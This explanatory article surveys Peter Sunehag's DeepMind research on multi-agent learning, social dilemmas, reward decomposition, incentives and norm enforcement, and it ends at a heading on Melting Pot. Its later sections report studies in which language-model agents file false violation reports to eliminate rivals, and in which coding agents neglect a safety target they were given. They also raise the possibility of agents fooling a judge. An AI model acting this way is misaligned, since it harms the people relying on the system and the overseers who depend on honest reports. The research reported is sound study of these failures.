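# Peter Sunehag's research at DeepMind on cooperation, social norms and learning agents

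## Sunehag's work with Leibo's group and the problem of social dilemmas

Peter Sunehag is a researcher at Google DeepMind who works on multi-agent learning, the study of how several artificial agents learn while acting in the same world. Since 2017 he has written mostly with Joel Leibo, whose group at DeepMind uses such agents to study cooperation, conflict and social norms. In the group's recent papers, Leibo, Sunehag and their co-authors also discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They argue that AI systems should fit into societies whose members disagree, instead of matching one set of values. Leibo (2025) said in the talk *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that what suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a customer-service representative.

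From 2010 to 2015, Sunehag worked with Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealised agent AIXI, on what a single learning agent can achieve in an unknown environment. The multi-agent papers begin in 2017. The list below follows his entry in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography, with one paper from 2026 added. "Led" means that Sunehag is the first author.

- 2017: *Value-Decomposition Networks*, on dividing a team's reward among its members (led)
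- 2018: *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, on learning in populations that grow and shrink
- 2019: a paper on flocking and symbiosis among agents in simulated ecosystems (led)
- 2020: *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, on agents that reward one another
- 2021 and 2022: two versions of Melting Pot, a test suite that places agents among unfamiliar partners
- 2023: *Diversity Through Exclusion*, on finding several ways to earn reward in one environment (led)
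- 2023: a survey of the field by Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*
- 2024: the first paper on the theory of appropriateness
- 2025: *Simulation Streams*, on controlling language models in simulations, written with Leibo alone (led)
- 2026: a restatement of the theory by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*

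Calling these papers a program is an outsider's description. Their author lists vary, although Leibo is an author on every paper except the one from 2020. Sunehag is the sole author of only two papers listed on dblp, one from 2004 on a problem in pure mathematics and one from 2007 on why words cluster in texts. He appears to have published no statement on alignment by himself. The position on alignment in the later papers is therefore a joint one, and it is impossible to tell from them how closely it matches his own view.

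### Learning among other learners

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of the state of its world, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, with γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

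One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can from then on. After the agent acts, receives reward *r* and reaches a new state *s′*, it moves its old estimate slightly towards *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the new state. Mathematicians have proved that these estimates converge on the right values in a finite world with fixed rules if the step sizes are suitably chosen.

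In a Markov game, several agents act in one world. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a separate reward function for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions, which is the important difference from the single-agent case. In most of the games that Leibo's group studies, each agent sees only part of the state.

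This undermines the convergence result. Suppose agent A has learned that a corridor is always free, and agent B, which is still learning, starts to use it. The rules of the game haven't changed, but A's estimates are now wrong, and once A adapts, B's estimates become outdated too. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The crudest way to handle it is to ignore it and let every agent treat the others as part of the environment, which Du and colleagues call independent learning. This scales well to many agents, but performance suffers.

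### Four payoffs

Agents can also learn perfectly well, each for itself, and still end up badly off together. The simplest model of this trouble is a game with two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. It has four payoffs:

- R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate
- P, the punishment each gets when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator

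The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than cooperating while the other player defects. The third makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives players a motive to defect anyway. Game theorists call T > R greed and P > S fear, and the three classic dilemmas differ in which of these they include.

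| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the other player defects, cooperating gets 0 and defecting gets 1. Defecting is worth one point more in either case, so two players who consider only their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stag Hunt is milder because, if the other player cooperates, cooperating gets 4 and defecting only 3, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will cooperate.

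### From actions to policies

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) carried this idea over to learning agents in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Sunehag was not an author, but they thank him for discussions. They argued that cooperating in real dilemmas takes time and comes in degrees, unlike choosing between two buttons. Each party sees only part of the situation, can respond to what the other has begun to do, and must learn how to carry out a decision to cooperate or defect. On this view, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, not of single actions.

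Their definition keeps the four payoffs but measures them by experiment. The experimenter picks a measurable behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The experimenter then has pairs of policies play the Markov game and averages their returns. The average return is R for each of two cooperators and P for each of two defectors. In a mixed pair, it is S for the cooperator and T for the defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four averages satisfy the inequalities from some starting state.

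Leibo and colleagues tried this on two small grid worlds with two independent Q-learners in each. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for a while but earn no points, so the only benefit of firing is having the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, the players had learned to fire often where apples were scarce or where removal lasted a long time. They were less aggressive where apples were plentiful. Most of the settings that met the test for a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Fear arises in them because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

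In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are close by. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Either they met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. The payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on the size of the group bonus and how near the partner had to be.

Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore have the same kind of payoff table, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. The table alone would not predict this difference. Their explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering that is defection, since hitting a moving rival takes skill, while an agent can pick apples with little regard for its rival. In Wolfpack it is hunting as a pair. Other changes to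 the agents had the same effect in both games. For example, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily, probably because removing a rival in Gathering brings a reward only later.

I would not infer much about capable AI systems from the network result alone, since it rests on a comparison of two network sizes, and the default network had just two layers of 32 units.

 

The reasoning behind it does carry over. Whether more ability brings more cooperation depends on which behaviour is harder to learn in the situation. DeepMind's blog post on the same experiments, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, went further and proposed using such agents to test policies for the economy, traffic and the environment, but two grid worlds with two players each are weak evidence that this would work.

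The definition extends to larger groups. Du and colleagues compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators rises. Fear then means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do. The minimum viable coalition is the smallest group of cooperators whose members each do better than they would if everybody defected. The larger it is, the more coordination it generally takes to escape the dilemma.

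### The cooperative AI agenda

Three years after the Gathering experiments, Leibo joined a wider attempt to make cooperation a research field of its own. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Sunehag did not co-write, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues defined cooperative AI as research that helps humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They thought the field had spent too much effort on chess, go, poker and other contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a rough keyword count, such contests accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

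The agenda names four capacities, and simple games show why each matters. The first is understanding. A researcher who would happily work on either of two problems, as long as a colleague joins in, may pick the wrong one because they don't know which the colleague prefers. The second is communication. In the Stag Hunt, both players can know all the payoffs and still fail to coordinate, but an announcement is enough to solve this because the speaker gains by keeping to it. Announcements are less effective in Chicken, where a driver can pretend not to have heard. The third capacity, commitment, helps there because it lets a player bind themselves credibly. It also solves the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player can commit to cooperating exactly when the other does. When these three are not enough, people need the fourth, institutions, which range from informal norms to courts and either change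 the payoffs or determine which of several stable outcomes a group reaches.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished cooperative AI from alignment. Alignment is a "vertical" problem between a machine and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Cooperative AI addresses the "horizontal" problem among several principals whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. Leibo and colleagues have since turned against taking preferences as given. In their 2026 paper, they object that modellers have to choose the payoffs by hand, and that small shifts in the payoffs' ordering can change the results dramatically.

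The agenda openly discusses its own risks. Agents that cooperate well with one another can use that skill to exclude others, and the ability to make credible promises is closely related to the ability to make credible threats.

### Common goals and mixed motives

The 2023 review that Sunehag co-wrote divides cooperation into two problems, using football as an example. Players who care only about winning have a common goal. They need to find the best strategy and carry it out, and a player who knew that strategy would be content to follow it. If each player also receives a bonus for every goal he scores, the setting becomes mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and a forward may shoot when he should have passed. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the game becomes a social dilemma.

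When agents share a common goal, they all receive the same reward, which makes it hard to work out whose actions earned it. An agent that does something useless may get the same reward as one that does something useful. Du and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. One result is the "lazy agent", which contributes little while its teammates bring in the reward.

Teams of language models have a comparable weakness, even though nobody trains them together on a shared reward. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the patient safety target and the cost target. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower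 than that of a program built by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. Much of the shortfall came from agents that kept to their assigned parts and left the safety of the whole program to others. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent authorized to enforce it.

Mixed-motive settings make learning easier in one respect, since each agent learns from its own reward. But they have many stable outcomes that are poor for everyone, and training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to avoid them. It is also not obvious what a good outcome would be. A designer can add up all the rewards, or look only at the worst-off agent, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed for societies. The total can be high even when one agent gets almost nothing, so Du and colleagues suggest also reporting a measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient.

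## How agents learn to cooperate: shared reward, incentives and sanctions

### Dividing a team's reward

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) addressed the credit assignment problem in teams that share one reward. They found a problem with each of the two obvious ways to train such a team.

Each agent in a team can learn separately from the team reward. An agent that sees only its own surroundings then gets what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. For example, if it turns left just as a teammate it can't see delivers an item, the team scores and the agent raises its estimate of the value of turning left, although turning left achieved nothing.

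The other way is to treat the whole team as a single agent that sees everything and picks everyone's actions. The number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable as agents are added. Each agent in this study had 8 actions, so two agents had 64 combinations and ten would have had over a billion. Central training also produced lazy agents. Once one agent has a useful policy, the other's random experiments tend to interfere and lower the team's reward, so the other learns to do little. Similarly, in a football team that learns only from goals scored, the weaker player may stop shooting because his shots turn out worse than his teammate's.

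Value decomposition gives each agent its own estimate but trains only the total. Write *h*ᵢ for everything agent *i* has observed and done so far, and *a*ᵢ for its next action. The assumption is that the return the whole team can expect is roughly a sum:

Q(*h*₁, …, *h*_d, *a*₁, …, *a*_d) ≈ Q₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + … + Q_d(*h*_d, *a*_d)

Training applies the usual Q-learning update to the sum and passes the error back into every agent's network. The training data doesn't record which agent earned each reward, but each term depends on only one agent's history and action, so it can predict only the rewards that agent's own observations point to. An agent about to deliver an item can see the drop point, while its teammate across the map can't, so the coming reward ends up mostly in the first agent's term. When Sunehag and colleagues plotted the two terms during a game, they found that each term mostly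 predicted the rewards its own agent earned.

The sum also lets the agents act independently after training, without a central controller or messages, because each agent's action affects only one term. For example, if Q₁ is 5 for advancing and 3 for waiting, and Q₂ is 2 for advancing and 4 for waiting, the largest possible sum is 5 + 4 = 9. The agents reach it when each picks the action with the larger value in its own term.

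Sunehag and colleagues tested this on pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent saw only 5 by 5 squares. In Fetch, the agents carry items across the map, earning 3 points for a pickup and 5 for a delivery. In Switch, they have to reach opposite ends of a map and may meet in a narrow corridor, where one must back out. In Checkers, one agent gains 10 points for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the other gains or loses only 1. The second agent should therefore eat the lemons that block the way and leave the apples to the first. Fetch and Switch had three maps each and Checkers had one, which made seven tasks. The researchers compared nine architectures and ran each one ten times per task, for 50,000 episodes per run. The architectures differed in whether they used the sum, shared network weights between the agents, told each agent its role, passed information between the agents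 or controlled them centrally.

The architectures that gave each agent its own term in the sum did much better on average than independent learners or full central control. A centralised agent that also used the sum performed between these two groups. The sum did not always prevent laziness. In Fetch with a single corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network weights. Sharing weights and telling each agent its role solved that task perfectly, but sharing caused problems in Checkers, where one agent's rewards are ten times the other's. The experiments used only teams of two, and the paper left larger teams to future work.

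A sum also cannot represent two actions being valuable only together. Suppose a door opens only if both agents push it, and opening it earns a reward of 1. If they try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.75 when both push, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. The predictions are wrong, but both agents still choose to push. Now suppose there are two doors and the agents earn the reward only if they choose the same one. The best-fitting sum is 0.5 for every combination, so it gives the agents no reason to prefer one combination over another.

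QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a learned function whose total never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can still choose alone, and the function can represent the first door problem exactly. It can't represent the second, because which door is better for one agent depends on the other's choice. Son and colleagues later designed QTRAN to remove QMIX's restriction on the function.

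### Paying other agents

All of these methods need a common reward, which agents working for different owners don't have. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which Sunehag co-wrote, each agent keeps its own reward and can also give rewards to the others.

Each agent has a policy and a separate incentive function, both neural networks. The incentive function takes in the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each of the other agents, between zero and a cap of 2 or 3 points. The recipients add these rewards to their ordinary reward and learn from the total.

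It would be simpler to add "pay" to the list of actions, but reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode. A payment usually has its effect several episodes later, once the recipient has learned from it. Yang and colleagues therefore train the incentive function through the recipient's learning:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its total reward, payments included.
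3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase the reward that it gets from the environment in the second episode.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus. A slightly larger incentive for an action would have shifted the recipient's policy further towards that action, which would have changed the giver's reward. Multiplying these two effects and summing over all recipients gives the direction in which to change the incentives. The giver's objective also subtracts a penalty, equal to the total incentives it gave times a weight α. If α is zero, nothing discourages pointless incentives, but if it is too large, incentives fall to zero before anyone has learned to respond to them.

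In the Escape Room game, an agent can gain by rewarding another agent. One agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Staying put brings 0, so without an incentive, an agent that considers only its own reward never pulls the lever. If the other agent gives it 2 points for pulling, the lever-puller ends up with −1 + 2 = +1. With α set to 1, as in these experiments, the giver ends up with 10 − 2 = 8. Any reward above 1 point would be enough, so the giver could do better by giving 1.1.

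The points aren't truly transferred, however, because the recipient's policy learns from the extra 2 points, while the giver's deduction is used only to train its incentive function, not its policy.

The pair can earn at most 10 − 1 = 9 points from the environment. Over 20 runs, the paying agents came close to this. They also came close to the maximum of 8 in a three-player version where two agents must pull the lever. Ordinary learners ended below zero, and learners with a simple "pay" action succeeded in only some runs.

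Yang and colleagues proved that two agents that learn to reward each other's actions converge on mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting therefore always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, so the recipient becomes more cooperative once the reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1. The giver gets 2 points more when the other player cooperates, whatever the giver does, so every update raises the reward for cooperating and lowers the reward for defecting until the gap passes 1.

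The proof assumes exact gradients and sets α to zero, so agents lose nothing by giving rewards. With α at 1, giving up a little over 1 point to gain 2 would still make sense, but the proof doesn't show that the agents would learn to do it. α was also zero in the experiments on this game.

When Yang and colleagues paired an ordinary learner with an agent that could give it rewards, the reward-giving agent defected and rewarded the learner for cooperating. The pair then received about −3 in total from the environment, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. An agent can thus use rewards to shift the burden of cooperating onto others, and the paper leaves open how to prevent such exploitation.

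Cleanup is a harder test. Two agents earn 1 point per apple, but apples stop growing if nobody clears the waste from a river, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. The agents that could reward each other divided the work, with one cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their score came close to that of a centrally trained pair, although the experiment had only five runs. Ordinary learners learned to clean but then competed for the apples. The rewards for cleaning became less accurate over time. After 40,000 episodes, the apple-picker was also rewarding shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because its partner no longer missed and so gave it no examples to learn from.

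The method requires a lot of knowledge about the other agents. In its basic form, the giver knows their policy parameters and how those parameters change in training. A decentralised version estimates the policies from observed behaviour, and it also solved both versions of Escape Room, but more slowly. Even in this version, the giver must know or estimate what the others see and what rewards they get, and the method assumes that they use reinforcement learning. The giver accounts for only one learning step ahead, and recipients can't refuse an incentive. Companies would rarely share this much about their agents, and people can't publish their rewards.

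### Punishing in step with the group

Two papers from Leibo's group, neither co-authored by Sunehag, study punishment, which needs less private information. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) assumed only that everyone can see who sanctioned whom and in what situation. Their example is drivers honking at one another, with a shared database of the honks.

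Each agent trains a classifier on the occasions when one agent is close enough to hit another with a "zapping" beam. The classifier receives the image that the first agent saw and learns to predict whether that agent fired. An agent also receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove, and a penalty for zapping when it predicts no disapproval. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice as large as the bonus. The agents learn which behaviour is wrong only from the group's earlier punishments, which start out largely random.

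In one of the two test games, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. The agents do best if they all plant the same colour, but half of them prefer red and half green, and everyone would rather eat than plant. The agents take on the colour they last planted and usually turn grey when they eat, so others can recognise free-riders. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon after costs it 10 points. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean.

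Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. In both, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average than agents without it, even after subtracting the losses from being zapped. In the berry game, the leading colour grew to cover more than half of the field on average. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement came from a difference in whom the agents zapped.

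The classifier amplifies whatever pattern appears first, good or bad, and some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. The researchers had to freeze the classifier after 50 million steps because the early gains otherwise faded. They suspect that it loses the ability to judge behaviour that punishment has eliminated, but they could not establish this. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw first-hand did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record.

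In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to enforce rules fixed in advance. Eight agents forage among 24 types of berry worth 4 points each. The only effect of eating the one poisonous type is that, 100 steps later, every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. This delay makes it very hard to work out which berry caused the drop.

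The experiment compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry, the "silly rule". Firing the punishing beam took 20 points from the shooter, and a hit took 35 from the target. If the target was a rule-breaker, the shooter received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Each correct punishment therefore lowered the group's total by 20 points, and each mistaken one lowered it by 55.

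Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They avoided it better with the one useful rule, and better still throughout training when the silly rule was added. Some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while those with both rules did not. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attributes the silly rule's benefit to extra practice at enforcement. Spotting and hitting a rule-breaker is the same skill for every rule, so the silly rule gives agents more chances to learn it. Agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but that becomes easier once punishment is reliable.

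The benefit to the group's total reward was more limited. In the 2020 experiments, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant gain in three near the middle, two of which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain probably didn't last because of the burden of enforcing a pointless rule.

Both papers give agents a built-in reward for punishing, a bonus in one and 35 points in the other. They show how agents can learn whom to punish and how, but not why anyone would start punishing when it leaves them worse off. In its later theory of appropriateness, the group tries to explain norms without rewards.

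### Language models as enforcers

Language models can already interpret rules, so researchers can test whether they create and enforce norms without first training agents from scratch. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of language-model agents share a fish stock. The agents saw their own results and some of their neighbours', but no table of payoffs. They could punish a neighbour at a loss to themselves, and each round they voted on a norm written in plain words. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

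With fast-growing fish, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while those running GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted around 30. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the effect of removing parts of the system, which Gupta and colleagues also tested. Groups that could neither vote nor see how others were doing lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only see others' results and 27.1 for groups that could only vote. An explicit agreement seems to have helped much more than imitation, perhaps because agents who imitate copy whoever is currently overfishing. The evidence on punishment is weaker because the researchers removed it only in a simulation with simple rule-following agents, where cooperation soon collapsed.

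Enforcement is harder when some agents are dishonest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt put language-model agents in competition as social media marketers, chatbot services and fishing companies. The agents received written norms to follow and could report violations. Half of them were bad actors. Some were prompted to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system, and others were fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, with no training on reporting.

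Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target from the game. The fine-tuned bad agents used false reports to remove competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot settings good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same models reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since overfishing by one company hurts everyone who shares the lake, while a marketer benefits from removing any rival.

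They then tried four other mechanisms:

- **Checked:** a small language model checks each report before anyone is removed.
- **Backfire:** the same check, but a rejected report removes the agent that filed it.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reliability score, and a check takes place only when the combined scores of those reporting a target reach a threshold.
- **EscRepVote:** RepVote with penalties that grow with each false report.

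In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reliability of (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*). A newcomer starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check, so its report alone triggers one. An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote therefore counts the first false report as *k* false reports, the second as 2*k*, and so on. With *k* = 3, an agent with no valid reports falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. Four reporters with a score of 0.17 would be needed to trigger a check.

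The table gives the results against the fine-tuned bad agents. The score measures how well a mechanism removes violators while sparing the others, and random removal would score 1.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

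EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Backfire did best against several groups of agents prompted to abuse the system, because it quickly removed those that filed many false reports. But it removed honest agents for a single mistake, and it did worse than chance against fine-tuned chatbots.

These results suggest a weakness in the design by Vinitsky and colleagues. Their classifier treats every punishment as equally good evidence of what the group disapproves of, so agents that punish strategically could teach the others a false norm. Weighting each sanction by the reliability of the agent behind it might help, but Ye and Steinhardt's scores depend on a judge that already has the norms in writing, and a group still working out its norms has no such judge. A capable agent might also learn to fool the judge, which Ye and Steinhardt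 did not test.

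## Diverse populations and tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can settle into habits that work only within their group, or into the first tolerable way they find to earn reward. Sunehag and his co-authors have used competition to push agents out of such habits, and have built tests that place trained agents among unfamiliar partners.

### Competition for niches

Ecologists hold that two species cannot live off the same limited resource for long, because the one that uses it slightly better displaces the other. They call this competitive exclusion. In this work, a niche is one of several distinct ways to earn reward in an environment. A learning agent usually does whatever raises its immediate reward, so it tends to stay in the first decent niche it reaches. If other agents already occupy that niche, it yields less reward, which gives a newcomer a reason to go elsewhere.

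Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, built this pressure into training. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. The agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. They live on "islands", which are separate copies of the same game. Each round of training has four steps:

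1. Each species assigns its members to islands at random, with a certain probability for each island.
2. The agents on each island play an episode together.
3. Each species updates its network using the experience of all its members.
4. Each species raises the probability of the islands where its members earned more.

The probability of island *i* is e^*w*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*w*ⱼ over all islands, and step 4 adjusts the weights *w*. An extra term keeps a few members on the less successful islands. The total number of agents, and therefore the amount of computation, stays fixed, so one island can grow only if others shrink. As successful islands become crowded, a strategy that worked for a few agents may stop working.

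In the game Clamity, crowding helps agents find rich nutrient patches they would otherwise miss. Each agent starts as a clam larva in the middle of a 36 by 60 grid and can either swim or settle. Once it settles, it grows a shell, can't move again, and earns reward in proportion to the shell's size until the episode ends at step 250. The rich patches are more than 10 steps away. A lone learner doesn't find them because every step spent swimming delays its reward, so it learns to settle earlier and earlier, until it settles on the first step. When there are many clams, settling immediately fails because shells that touch each other filter no food. The agents learn to swim apart, and some of them reach the patches.

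Leibo and colleagues then tested the agents alone. Those trained in changing populations consistently went to the patches once they had discovered them, while those trained alone never did. A curiosity bonus, an extra reward for observations that the agent predicts badly, led lone learners to the patches only occasionally. The researchers also tried a fixed population of 32, roughly the size that most of the changing populations had reached on their best islands. These agents found the patches too, but apparently less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling right away. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from crowding itself, but if the population can change, nobody needs to know the right crowd size beforehand.

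A second game, Allelopathy, tested whether species would specialise. Agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth. The reward rises with each consecutive shrub of the same type, up to 250, and drops back to 1 when the agent switches. Specialists in one type help specialists in the other by clearing away competing shrubs. Four species of 240 agents earned more reward than one species of 960, both in total and per agent. A single species could fill both roles, but its one network would have to hold both strategies and a way to decide which agent follows each. The result was similar when the more common shrub gave a reward of at most 8, which left its specialists with much less reward than the others.

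Competition can also bring agents together. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied a food chain of top predators, mid-level predators and prey. They simulated tens of agents in a three-dimensional physics environment and up to thousands on a flat grid. Each agent could sense and act only within a limited range. Groups from different species trained in many random combinations in parallel habitats. The networks could tell species apart but not individuals.

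Earlier simulations often included rewards or special actions that directly encouraged grouping. This one had none, so staying together could help an agent only indirectly. The agents still learned to coordinate with their own species and with others. This result supports the hypothesis that predator pressure and limited senses are enough to produce flocking and symbiosis among learning agents. It is weaker evidence about how real animals came to flock, because evolution and reinforcement learning are different processes.

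### Exclusion inside a single agent

Training many agents together has two drawbacks. Clamity required about 30 agents, and habits learned among competitors may not suit an agent that will later work alone. In *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) therefore moved the competition inside one agent.

The agent has several "heads", which share most of a neural network but make separate estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Each head therefore has its own policy. One head, picked at random, controls the agent for a whole episode. It learns from the rewards it earned, while the other heads learn as if the same actions had earned nothing. If head *i* was in control and the return was R, the loss that training reduces is

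(Qᵢ − R)² + (Σ_{j≠i} Qⱼ)²

The first term pulls the acting head's estimate towards the return, and the second pulls the sum of the other estimates towards zero. This adapts value decomposition, Sunehag's earlier method of writing a team's value as a sum. Here training doesn't have to determine which head earned the reward, because only one head acted.

Suppose two heads visit the same place equally often, it returns 25, and the network can't distinguish which head is acting. Each head's estimate moves towards 25 half the time and towards 0 the other half, so both end up at 12.5. An unoccupied place that returns only 18.75 then has a higher estimated value for either head.

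Sunehag and colleagues say each estimate is roughly R times the probability that its head is acting. This is exact in the two-head example. With nine heads in one place, the approximation would give R/9, but the loss as written is smallest when each estimate is R/65, because the second term squares the sum of eight estimates. Exclusion in a crowded niche is therefore stronger than the approximation suggests.

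The paper also says that this loss is never smaller than the ordinary value-decomposition loss, (Σ Qᵢ − R)², but it can be as small as half that loss. For example, if the acting head's estimate is 1 too high and the other estimates add up to 1, the new loss is 1² + 1² = 2, while the ordinary loss is (1 + 1)² = 4. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which use the new loss directly.

The simplest experiment uses a maze with coloured mushrooms. The agent can eat one per episode and collects its reward over 25 steps of digestion. Green and blue mushrooms are easy to reach, but the red one is out of the way in a corner. The agent acts at random only a tenth of the time, so it is unlikely to find the red mushroom by chance once it has learned a path to another. Sunehag and colleagues compared two agents with nine heads each that differed only in the second term of the loss.

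| Mushroom | Reward per step | Total | Heads without exclusion | Heads with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.25 | 31.25 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 1.0 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Green | 0.75 | 18.75 | 0 | 2 |

In both agents, every head first learned to reach a green or blue mushroom. Without exclusion, the heads that had started on green soon switched to blue, and all nine stayed there. With exclusion, five moved on to red. Exclusion raised the average over all heads only from 25 to about 27, because two heads remained on the worst mushroom, but a user can pick the best head and get 31.25.

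The other tasks use an artificial chemistry, in which agents carry molecules and receive rewards when certain reactions occur. In the smaller task, holding a red molecule gives a larger reward than holding a green one, but bringing two green molecules together gives 0.25, compared with 0.15 for two red ones. All nine heads of the ordinary agent kept choosing red molecules. With exclusion, two heads switched to pairs of green molecules early on, and eventually all nine did. Sunehag and colleagues suggest that exclusion fades as the network learns to recognise which head is acting, allowing several heads to share the best niche.

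In the larger task, an agent can get a small reward by holding a "distractor" molecule or a much larger one by keeping two cycles of reactions going and combining their by-products. An ordinary agent with one head never learned to do more than hold the distractor. Agents with two or nine heads and exclusion learned to run the cycles, after the researchers gave one head five times as many training episodes as each of the others. Unlike the maze experiment, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of exclusion from the effect of having several heads. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because replacing the other heads' negative rewards with zero could make a harmful place look better to them.

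### How Melting Pot tests agents

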